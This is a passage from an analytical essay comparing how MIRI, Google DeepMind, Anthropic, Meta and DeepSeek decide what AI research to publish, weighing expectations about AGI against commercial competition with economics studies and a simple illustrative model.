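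OpenAI seems to use the term AGI less than it did. Its April 2026 principles mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. A word count is a poor measure of belief, and the new document deals with the effects of each successive level of AI, so OpenAI may have found the old term less useful. If the drop did mean that OpenAI's leaders expected AGI later, the expectations explanation would predict a return to detailed papers on its best models.

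On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not released, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By contrast, it eventually released GPT-2 in full. The Next Web reported that many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that OpenAI warned that results without such proofs may contain errors.

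Mathematicians can check and build on these proofs without knowing how OpenAI trained the system that wrote them, so for them this may be nearly as good as ordinary publication. AI researchers who want to know why the model is good at mathematics learn much less, and so do OpenAI's rivals. Publishing the results therefore advertises the model while giving competitors little help. It also shares the benefits of a powerful system without sharing how to make one, which is close to what Sutskever proposed in 2016.

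## How MIRI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek decide what to publish

For most of OpenAI's history, its leaders expected AGI, needed investors and faced rivals at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these made the company secretive. Other organisations face different combinations of these pressures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on preventing a catastrophe from AGI, sells nothing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has strong rivals but lets anyone download its models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all have commercial uses for AI, but they differ in what they share and what they keep secret.

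There is much better evidence about what these five organisations publish than about what their leaders believe about AGI. Anyone can look up the publications, but outsiders know the leaders' beliefs only from what they tell the public, donors or investors.

### The reasons developers gave before ChatGPT

Between 2020 and 2022 several organisations built language models similar to GPT-3. Nearly all published the model's design and training settings, but most kept the training data and code private. Meta was apparently the first to give outsiders direct access to the weights of such a model, when it released OPT-175B in May 2022.

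Companies published training settings even though other developers could use them, probably in part because publishing helped with hiring, as Bostrom had suggested. EleutherAI, for example, a group of mostly part-time contributors trying to replicate GPT-3, based its settings on the GPT-3 paper because it lacked the resources to search for its own.

When developers withheld something, they usually wanted to protect commercial property or feared misuse. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all gave misuse as one reason. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, has said that Google held back its chatbot model LaMDA mainly because of ethical concerns, and that managers were genuinely worried. She also said Google was so wary of generative models that it hesitated to use them even in its own products. If Turc is right, Google was not yet protecting a product, though a scandal over a misused model would also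 have hurt its business.

Meta and BigScience, an international research project, argued for releasing their models because academics can't study the flaws of systems they can't access. Nvidia published the code for training its Megatron model but kept the trained model. The code encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips, whereas people who had the trained model might not need to train their own.

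Someone could give any of these reasons without having a view on when AGI will arrive, or while believing it is impossible.

### MIRI's secrecy without a product

MIRI did give AGI as its reason for restricting publication. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, who then led the institute, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the default of ordinary pre-publication review, under which a paper is published unless someone finds a reason to stop it.

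MIRI was working on what it calls deconfusion, making basic ideas such as "optimization" clear enough to reason about without talking nonsense. Soares worried that clearer ideas might also help people build more capable AI, and used two examples from mathematics to explain why he couldn't be sure. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's results could turn out like either, and that it might take many years to find out which.

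A short timeline weakens this argument. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already very close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little chance to influence capabilities research, so it would matter less if they became public. Many people at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but they disagreed with one another, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Bostrom thought almost the reverse, that secrecy about algorithms matters most when AGI is near. The views are compatible because Bostrom meant results that a rival could use immediately, while Soares meant ideas that might take a decade to become useful. Someone who expects AGI in three years could therefore have good reason to withhold an algorithm but publish a theory.

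MIRI had reasons besides danger for keeping its research private. Its researchers were in a hurry, and thought that explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders would take time and do little good. They also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. When they expected to share their work, they tended to avoid ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. Their hurry came from their fear of AGI, but many mathematicians who never think about AGI would also prefer to finish their work before sharing it.

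MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get feedback and raise money. Soares wrote that these difficulties were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. MIRI had nothing to sell, so it needed donors who would pay for research they couldn't read. By 2018 money had become less of a constraint, and MIRI no longer saw outreach as its main strength. It had feared AGI for a long time, so the fear alone doesn't explain why the policy began in 2018.

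In December 2020 MIRI announced that its secret research programme had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, which left much less for the non-disclosure policy to cover. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book in 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

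MIRI's leaders were at least as alarmed about AGI in 2025 as in 2018, but they had gone from withholding most of their new work to seeking as much attention as they could get. They now had a warning to share, which wouldn't help anyone build AGI. Outsiders still can't tell whether the withheld results were dangerous. Many may have been harmless, since the research programme failed by MIRI's own account, and outside criticism might have exposed its problems sooner.

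### Google DeepMind's embargo

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind published much of its research for years, including the methods behind its Go-playing systems and the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months.

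Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, in a comment Márquez repeats, that they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today.

DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. ITdaily traces the change to April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. That was five months after ChatGPT came out. The merged company gave teams working on its Gemini products more resources than it gave research teams.

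The kinds of papers DeepMind reportedly withheld are better evidence of its motives than the length of the embargo. A six-month delay on a new training method could come from fear of a race to AGI or from ordinary competition. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the researchers, managers also held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's. Managers sometimes blocked papers on rivals' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile, according to ITdaily. Someone who feared what AGI might do would normally want people to know about these weaknesses. An attacker could misuse some findings about vulnerabilities, but the researchers didn't give that as the reason, and it wouldn't explain withholding a table in which Gemini scores worse than ChatGPT.

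The founders' expectations also seem to have changed much less than the policy. In a blog post at the end of 2011, Legg put the mean of his forecast for human-level AGI at 2028 and said he hadn't changed it. In 2023 he still thought there was a 50% chance of it by 2028. But he didn't decide which papers to publish, and because 2028 gets closer every year, the same forecast could justify openness in 2012 and secrecy in 2025, in line with Bostrom's argument.

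Soares had suggested a version of this explanation before the Financial Times story, in a forum post he wrote as So8res after GPT-4 came out. He guessed that DeepMind had deliberately avoided hype about AGI since about 2016 and had kept some research private, but he presented no inside evidence. He thought this restraint was good for the world and probably bad for DeepMind's position in the race, and he regretted that DeepMind had published its Chinchilla paper.

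The Chinchilla paper, from March 2022, showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Other labs could learn from it that many of their models were too big for their training data. The finding was relevant to AGI and worth a lot of money, so concern about AGI or commercial interest could have led DeepMind to withhold it. DeepMind published it eight months before ChatGPT's release. Neither motive seems to have been very strong at the time, at least compared with the benefits of publishing.

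DeepMind's AlphaFold is a better test because it has little to do with AGI. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. DeepMind had already become less open about AlphaFold. It described AlphaFold 3 in a journal in May 2024 without releasing the code, then made the code available for academic use six months later, after scientists complained. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company, uses predictions like AlphaFold's to develop drugs. Fear of biological misuse may have contributed to the delay, but DeepMind mostly acted as one would expect of a company protecting something profitable.

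DeepMind tightened its publication rules without needing to win over investors of its own. Because Google funds it, DeepMind is the only major AI lab that isn't trying to go public while competing to build the best models, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The pressure to protect Gemini must therefore have come mainly from product competition rather than fundraising.

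Hassabis says AGI is close. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, critics quote his phrase "only a few short years" and argue that the industry self-regulation he proposes would be far too weak. In September 2026 he supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. By then he had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind but stayed with the company (Bonk 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*). If DeepMind's publication rules stay the same under new management, that would suggest they depend more on Google's position than on Hassabis's views.

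DeepMind's staff may not be free to explain how the rules work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that some British employees have contracts that forbid them for life from criticising the company. Two researchers who had resigned drew attention to the clause in October 2026. A Google executive then told staff that the company wouldn't enforce it against people who leave, and Google said it had dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, but existing contracts haven't changed. The researchers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how typical their experience was. Some of them said the limits on publishing had been a direct reason for leaving, as they were for Brundage at OpenAI.

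### Anthropic's two reasons for the same choice

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and expects very powerful AI soon. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026. In March 2023, Anthropic said in a statement of its core views that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in that area. It publishes a lot of research on alignment and interpretability.

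Anthropic's choice of what to publish is close to what Bostrom's analysis recommends for someone who thinks AGI is both near and dangerous. But, like OpenAI's similar choice, it would also suit a company with no opinion about AGI, so we can't tell from it which motive matters more.

Anthropic's early history is better evidence. The company finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and gained a huge lead in public attention, and Claude came out only in March 2023. The delay probably hurt Anthropic a great deal, though nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would be. However, this was a decision about releasing a model rather than publishing research.

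Anthropic has also published methods that rivals could use. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", published in December 2022, explains how to train a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles. The method saves money by reducing the need for people to label harmful answers. A company interested only in its lead over rivals might have kept it secret. Anthropic presumably published it to help others build safer models, though doing so also advertised the company's approach.

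On the other hand, several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, helped write OpenAI's detailed GPT-3 paper in 2020, and Anthropic has never published the same details about Claude. The founders were already worried about advanced AI in 2020, so worry by itself doesn't explain the difference. They may have come to expect AGI sooner, or they may have had more to lose from publishing once they owned the company.

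In 2026 Anthropic restricted the full version of its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners after warning that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, Sherwood News reports. Its public counterpart, Fable 5, has additional safeguards. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos, at least temporarily. But the danger was that hackers would use the model, which someone could worry about without expecting AGI.

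### Meta's change of mind about open weights

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it can give models away without losing its main income. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in a July 2024 letter in favour of open-source AI, where he wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. He also wrote that he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed platform, and argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

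In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and make it open source, as long as it could do so responsibly. In an interview that April, he said Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed so much that this seemed irresponsible. OpenAI's leaders had also said in 2016 that they might become less open later.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "now in sight". He said it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. His expectation seems to have changed Meta's policy, as he had said it might.

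Speaking to investors the same day, he also gave a commercial reason. He said some models had become so large that few people could use them, and Meta wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors. He added that his thinking hadn't really changed, because Meta had never released everything. But Meta's situation had changed. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users that spring, and it was spending enormous sums to hire researchers for a new superintelligence lab, which gave it more reason to keep their results to itself.

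By 2026 Meta had both closed and open-weight models. If it closes its most capable models for safety, it will also be closing the ones worth the most money, so the pattern can't show which of Zuckerberg's two reasons matters more. A better test would be whether Meta releases the weights of a model that is dangerous in some specialised way but has little commercial value.

Meta had also become less open in a way that Zuckerberg's talk of superintelligence doesn't explain. Its Transparency Index score almost halved between 2024 and 2025, while it was still offering open weights. Zuckerberg's letters are mostly about whether people can download the models, and much less about how Meta makes them. LeCun, who ran much of Meta's longer-term research and favoured openness, left during the same period, which may have weakened support for publishing inside the company.

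### Why DeepSeek publishes

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, and its stated aim is AGI. Before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, he said that publishing papers and releasing models didn't lose the company much, that technologists find it rewarding to have others follow their work, and that openness attracts talent (Fortune, 2025). He also thought that secrecy wouldn't work, because keeping its models closed couldn't stop others from catching up with OpenAI, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

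Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) contains a summary and leaked transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026. According to it, Liang says that even DeepSeek's strongest future models will be open. He argues that the market is big enough to share, and that restraint and sharing make DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI. Huxiu warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. Speech-recognition software transcribed the meeting, AI edited the result, and the transcript doesn't identify the speakers.

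Other reports give the main points some support. Two days after the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research before commercialisation. In July, The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported more cautiously that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open.

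The transcript also explains why DeepSeek loses little income by letting anyone download its models and sell access to them. DeepSeek sets its prices just high enough to earn back the cost of its hardware in ten months, and Liang says other companies can't make a profit by running its models at those prices. Most of its revenue comes from business customers who pay to use the models on DeepSeek's own computers, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If DeepSeek can run its models more cheaply than anyone else, it can afford to publish the weights whatever it believes about AGI.

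Liang therefore gives up less by being open than it might seem, but his openness probably isn't just a sales strategy. He told investors that he earns only a "reasonable" profit and that income is a by-product of research. ChinaTalk adds that DeepSeek once considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. Employees can spend at least half their time on research they choose themselves. These claims would be unlikely to impress investors interested only in profit, though they might attract investors who hope for AGI.

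So far DeepSeek has done what Liang said it would. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has released all its models since R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them for almost any purpose. When it published a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it intended to make that model open source too, according to DT Next's *AI Hegemony*. On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models for large numbers of customers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, said the release was meant to help AGI arrive sooner and described the opponent as time rather than other developers.

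DeepInfer is among the hardest of DeepSeek's publications to explain by competition alone. If low running costs are what stop other companies from undercutting DeepSeek, then software that lowers those costs is one of the things it should most want to keep to itself. Other companies might still lack the hardware or skill to match DeepSeek's prices, even with the software.

DeepSeek publishes detailed papers on its training methods but withholds its training data, which fits its low score on the Transparency Index.

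DeepSeek may also find it harder to stay open. In 2026 it completed its first fundraising round, at a valuation of roughly $52 billion, after years of refusing outside money, The Standard reports. Liang says computing power is his biggest constraint, and estimates that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about a tenth of what the leading American labs have. While DeepSeek is behind, others have less to copy from it. Its commitment to openness would be clearer if it overtook the American labs and kept publishing.

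According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour conversation with investors. He may worry about them privately, since an investor meeting is an unlikely place to say so. But if he thinks AGI will be good for humanity, publishing whatever brings it closer is the obvious choice.

### The five organisations compared

The table sets out each organisation's position as its leaders, staff or publications describe it.

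| Organisation | Leaders on AGI | What it sells, and market position | What it publishes | What it withholds | Reason for withholding or openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Likely to be catastrophic; date uncertain | Nothing; depends on donors | Now mostly warnings and policy work | Most new research from 2018 | Results might speed up capabilities; researchers think more freely |
| Google DeepMind | A few years away; progress should slow | Gemini and other Google products; a leader, with a rich parent | A lot of research, some of it late | "Strategic" papers for six months; some others entirely | Protecting its lead, according to staff |
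| Anthropic | Powerful AI very soon, and dangerous | Access to Claude; a leader | Safety and interpretability research | Most capabilities research; weights | Not speeding up capabilities |
| Meta | Superintelligence is in sight | Advertising; trying to catch up with the leaders | Weights of some models | Weights of others; many training details | Safety, and not helping competitors |
| DeepSeek | The company's main aim; dangers not raised with investors | Cheap access to its models; short of computing power | Weights, methods and some software | Training data | Openness attracts talent, costs little and brings AGI closer |

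All five organisations take AGI or something like it seriously, but they publish very different things, so believing in AGI doesn't by itself make an organisation open or secretive. MIRI became secretive without having a product, and DeepSeek has stayed fairly open while competing for customers. Five cases are enough to refute a general rule, because that takes only one clear exception.

Five organisations are far too few to show how much expectations matter. They also differ in size, country, funding, legal form and business model, and with more differences than organisations, the effect of expectations can't be isolated. MIRI and DeepSeek seem to disagree mainly about whether AGI would be a disaster. That would explain their opposite policies very well, but so might the fact that MIRI is an American charity and DeepSeek is a Chinese company with cheap computing to sell. The five are also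 not a random sample, because people write about them largely for their unusual policies.

The kind of work each organisation withholds is better evidence of its reasons than the amount. MIRI withheld abstract theory that no company would have paid for, which is difficult to explain except by its beliefs about AGI. Those beliefs can't explain why DeepMind reportedly withheld papers that made Gemini look bad. For most other findings, including nearly everything Anthropic and Meta withhold, fear of AGI and fear of competitors would lead to the same decision.

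A manager who blocks a paper presumably writes down the reason in the lab's review records. A list of these reasons would show how often the lab worried about danger and how often about competitors such as Google or OpenAI, even if it left out the papers' titles. A lab that says it withholds research for safety could publish such a list without revealing anything dangerous.

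## Commercial competition as an explanation of secrecy

Companies kept research from their rivals long before any of them tried to build AGI, so ordinary business motives might explain much of the secrecy at AI labs, whatever their leaders expect. Economists have studied these motives in other industries for decades. In those studies, they measured what companies publish, how rivals use it, and how much pay scientists will give up to publish, but not anyone's expectations about AGI.

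### What a company gains from publishing

According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*, businesses in the United States spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018. About a fifth of that went to research, which companies usually can't patent. It seems odd that they often give this work away by publishing it in journals.

One reason companies let scientists publish is recruitment. Many scientists want to publish, either for recognition or because papers help them get their next job, and they may accept lower pay from an employer that allows it. The difference in pay is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, dealt with this by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship.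 Of these, 66 had received more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. He asked about salary, whether the employer allowed and rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue earlier research.

Stern found that among job offers made to the same person, those from more science-oriented employers paid about 20% less, according to *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Williams, 2015). The result was similar when he left out university jobs. The discount disappeared when he compared offers across people, which suggests that differences in ability hid it in that comparison.

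The sample of 66 young biologists is small, and they may not resemble AI researchers choosing between very large pay packages. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates and found that some were unwilling to give up publishing, while others were more flexible. A company that restricts publication can therefore replace some of the researchers it loses with others who care less about publishing.

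A hypothetical lab pays 200 researchers $500,000 a year each and lets them publish. If Stern's discount applied, the lab would have to pay about a quarter more, or an extra $25 million a year, to hire the same people without that freedom. That is a lot for a small startup, but very little compared with what a frontier lab spends on computing power.

Publishing also builds a company's reputation with customers. ServiceNow, which sells business software, has a 55-person AI research group. Nicolas Chapados, its vice-president of research, says in *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) that the group helps prove to potential customers and hires that the company is serious about AI. The group also works out which new developments elsewhere are worth pursuing. Economists call this ability to learn from other people's research "absorptive capacity".

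A company can also gain if others adopt its tools. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in early 2024 that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build new ideas into its own products. This gives companies more reason to release code and models than papers, since a paper alone rarely sets a standard.

### What rivals gain

A company has to weigh these gains against spillovers, the benefits that rivals get from research they didn't pay for. For example, discoveries made at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in the 1970s often ended up in the products of other companies, including Apple and Microsoft, although Xerox earned a lot from one discovery, the laser printer.

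In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) tested whether companies respond to spillovers. Their March 2020 manuscript describes data on 3,807 American manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015, and about 800,000 scientific papers by the companies' staff. They treated a patent's citation of one of these papers as a sign that the invention had used the research. They counted citations from the company's own patents and from other companies' patents, giving more weight to those from companies that sold similar products.

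Companies published more when their own patents had cited their research, and less when rivals' patents had. Twice as many citations from a company's own patents was associated with roughly 5% more papers, and twice as many from rivals' patents with roughly 5% fewer. A company's research also added less to its stock market value if rivals used it.

The 5% figure for rivals may well be too low. When a field becomes promising, a company does more research in it and its rivals cite that research more, which makes rivals' use look less harmful than it is. Arora and colleagues therefore looked at the part of rivals' patenting that depended on research tax credits, which make inventing cheaper for reasons that have little to do with how promising a field is. Measured this way, a doubling of citations from rivals was associated with about 10% fewer papers, and it took about two citations from the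 company's own patents to make up for three from rivals. Arora and colleagues still don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

Much of other companies' use of published corporate research probably did no harm to the companies that published it. Companies with at least one cited paper received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting for how closely the companies competed. Frontier labs sell similar services to many of the same customers, so close rivals probably account for a larger share of the use of their research.

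Arora and colleagues use papers as their measure of research, which is the main weakness of their study as evidence about secrecy. A company that kept doing the same research but published half as much of it would look the same in their data as one that cut its research by half. Their results could therefore mean that companies hide research from rivals or that they stop doing it, and frontier labs have plainly not stopped. The sample also ends in 2015 and covers only manufacturers, which probably excludes most of the companies that now lead AI.

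There is some anecdotal evidence of spillovers in AI. Sara Hooker, who ran the research arm of the Toronto startup Cohere, told Hemmadi in 2024 that open models were further behind commercial ones at handling images and sound than at handling text. She said this was because the field had begun work on language models when company labs were still publishing more. If she was right, rivals had learned a lot from those papers, and the labs had a good commercial reason to stop publishing.

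### Secrecy in other industries

In most industries, companies have relied on secrecy more than on patents. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed managers at 1,478 research labs in American manufacturing in 1994, with a response rate of 54% among eligible labs. They asked managers what share of their lab's innovations each method had protected effectively. Secrecy and lead time (getting to market first) each scored just over 50% for new products, and patents scored lowest of the main methods. Secrecy scored highest in 17 of 34 industry groups, and lead time in 13.

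Secrecy was clearly the most effective method of protecting new production processes. Outsiders can buy a product and take it apart, but they rarely see how the company made it. Similarly, anyone can question a chatbot, but its training happens out of sight, so a lab that stops publishing can keep at least some of its training method secret. DeepMind's six-month embargo looks more like an attempt to protect lead time than to keep methods secret, because rivals still get the paper once it has lost some of its value.

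Cohen and colleagues also compared their results with a survey from 1983. Among the 33 industries they could match, secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none in 1983 and in 24 in 1994. The two surveys used different scales, so the size of the change is uncertain. Respondents to a smaller National Science Foundation survey in 1995 also ranked secrecy well above patents. Cohen and colleagues don't know why secrecy became more important, but they report growing concern about how much a patent application reveals, and 24% of respondents gave this as the main reason for their latest decision not to patent an invention.

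So secrecy increased sharply across industries as different as semiconductors and food, at a time when very few of their managers can have been thinking about AGI. The increase at AI labs after 2022 can also be explained without AGI. If anything, the openness of company labs in the 2010s was unusual, and recruitment probably explains much of it. But Cohen and colleagues asked about secrecy in general and had no data on publication rules, and a company can keep a recipe secret while still letting its chemists write for journals.

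Smaller AI companies give commercial reasons for their own decisions about publishing. Richard Socher, chief executive of You.com, which makes AI assistants for workers, told Hemmadi that every major lab published all the time before ChatGPT, whose success showed how much money there was in selling models instead. He said publishing makes sense for a startup only once it is profitable. ServiceNow is less likely to publish about technology it is building into products. When it does publish, it replaces its own data with public data, and it sometimes files for legal protection first. Cohere has released a model that works in 101 languages, along with its training data, but withholds the data and some of the improvements behind its commercial models for business and safety reasons.

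Executives gave these explanations for their own policies, and their likely readers included customers and investors. But they had little reason to invent a commercial motive, since protecting a product is a less flattering reason for secrecy than protecting the public.

### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company publishes a finding if

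R > s(M + qA)

R is what the company gains from publishing, for example through easier hiring. The share of its advantage that it would lose to rivals is s, and M is the ordinary profit at stake. The chance that the company's lead results in AGI is q, and A is the extra value of reaching AGI. In every row of the table, R is 10, s is 0.1 and A is 1,000.

| Situation | M | q | Cost of publishing | Decision |
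|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small market, no AGI expected | 50 | 0 | 5 | Publish |
| Large market, no AGI expected | 150 | 0 | 15 | Withhold |
| Small market, AGI possible | 50 | 0.1 | 15 | Withhold |
| Large market, AGI possible | 150 | 0.1 | 25 | Withhold |
| Medium market, no AGI expected | 80 | 0 | 8 | Publish |
| Small market, AGI a remote chance | 50 | 0.04 | 9 | Publish |
| Medium market, AGI a remote chance | 80 | 0.04 | 12 | Withhold |

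The company with a large market and the one that thinks its lead might result in AGI would both lose 15 by publishing, so both withhold the finding. An outsider who sees only that decision can't tell the two companies apart.

The last three rows show how the two motives can combine. Neither a medium-sized market nor a remote chance of AGI is enough on its own to make the company withhold the finding, but together they are. In that case it makes no sense to ask whether competition or AGI was the real cause, and an executive who mentions only one of them may be telling the truth.

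The company also doesn't need to be confident about AGI to have a reason for secrecy. A 1% chance of a prize worth 10,000 has the same expected value as a 10% chance of one worth 1,000. Two executives with the same timeline could therefore make opposite decisions about publishing if one thinks the first company to build AGI will dominate the economy and the other thinks rivals will catch up within months. The large surveys of AI researchers cover dates and dangers, but not how much the winner would gain.

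The model covers only the wish to stay ahead. MIRI had no profit at stake and withheld research because it feared the consequences. To account for that, the model would need a separate term for harm to everyone. Liang Wenfeng, if his reported comments are genuine, sees less downside in helping rivals because he wants AGI to arrive. For someone like him, part of A would move to the other side of the inequality.

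### How to tell profit from AGI

Findings differ in M and A, so what researchers choose to withhold gives some information about their motives. AlphaFold 3 was worth money to drug companies but did little to bring AGI closer, while MIRI's abstract theory had no buyers but might have had some relevance to AGI. The findings that matter most to frontier labs, such as better ways to train language models, score high on both, so withholding them does little to distinguish the motives.

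Another test is whether a company becomes more open once its rivals have caught up. When rivals already know a method, s falls towards zero and the company has little advantage left to protect. The test helps to distinguish fear of danger from the two competitive motives, profit and the wish to win a race to AGI, but it can't separate those two from each other, because s multiplies both. A lab that withheld a method because terrorists might use it should keep withholding it after two competitors have discovered it, unless one of them publishes it, whereas a lab that cared only about its lead could publish the method and enjoy the credit.

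Such cases would be hard to find from outside, since a lab usually doesn't know for certain what its rivals have discovered in secret. One way it might find out is through staff who change employers.

The clearest comparison is with companies whose business doesn't depend on AGI. ServiceNow withholds work that is close to its products, much as the frontier labs do. This is good evidence that competition alone can make an AI company secretive. It doesn't show that competition is the only reason for secrecy at OpenAI or Anthropic, where leaders say much more about AGI. If a study found that frontier labs withheld more than companies like ServiceNow when the same amount of profit was at stake, the difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of expectations about AGI. Nobody has measured how much either group withholds at a given level of profit.

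Economic theory also predicts that a company will take more control as research gets closer to a product. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which scientists accept lower pay in return for choosing their own projects. Early in a line of research, success is far off and saving on salaries matters most, so the company does better by leaving scientists free. Near the end, the possible profit is large enough to justify paying higher salaries to direct their work. The model is about choosing projects rather than publishing. Language models turned from a research topic into a product around 2022, so on this account Google had reason to direct DeepMind's researchers more closely whether or not Demis Hassabis expected AGI.

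### Staff leaving Google DeepMind

If researchers value publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, stricter limits on publishing should make it harder for a lab to keep its researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures that seem to fit this prediction. They come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

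In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but in 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

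The fall in the ratio doesn't show how many more people left, because the ratio also falls when a lab hires fewer people. A lab that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12. If it then hires 60 and loses 30, the ratio falls to two. The ratio also falls to two if the lab hires only 20 and still loses 10, even though no more people leave than before. The starting ratio of 12 may also be too high, because Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted some of Google Brain's staff as new hires.

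The timing is also imprecise. Nolan gives the ratio for 2023 and 2026 but not for the months just before and after the rules changed, and reports differ on when they changed. Much else happened in those three years. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, compared with 27% at DeepMind, so DeepMind's share of new hires would have fallen even if researchers liked it as much as before. Five current and former employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

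Competition with OpenAI may have caused both DeepMind's restrictions on publishing and the departures from the lab. It gave Google a reason to protect its methods and to move people from open-ended research to Gemini. One former engineer said those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Someone who left because of that change might have left even if DeepMind had still let them publish everything.

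The researchers' destinations suggest that publication rules were not the main reason they left. Anthropic hired a quarter of those who left over the previous year, while Meta hired 21% and OpenAI 14%. Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, and OpenAI and Meta have both become less open about how they build their models. A researcher who cared mostly about publishing would be more likely to go to a university or a company with a more open policy. Some may have thought Anthropic would give them more freedom to publish on safety, but a pay rise and valuable shares are a simpler explanation for these moves.

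Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the researchers who left and 15.6% of those who joined. The embargo applied to generative AI, so one would expect it to drive these specialists away. Rivals also want to hire them most, so the figures fit both explanations. It would be more useful to compare two groups of DeepMind researchers whom rivals wanted equally, only one of which worked on embargoed topics, and see whether that group started leaving faster after the rules changed.

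### Research that makes the company look bad

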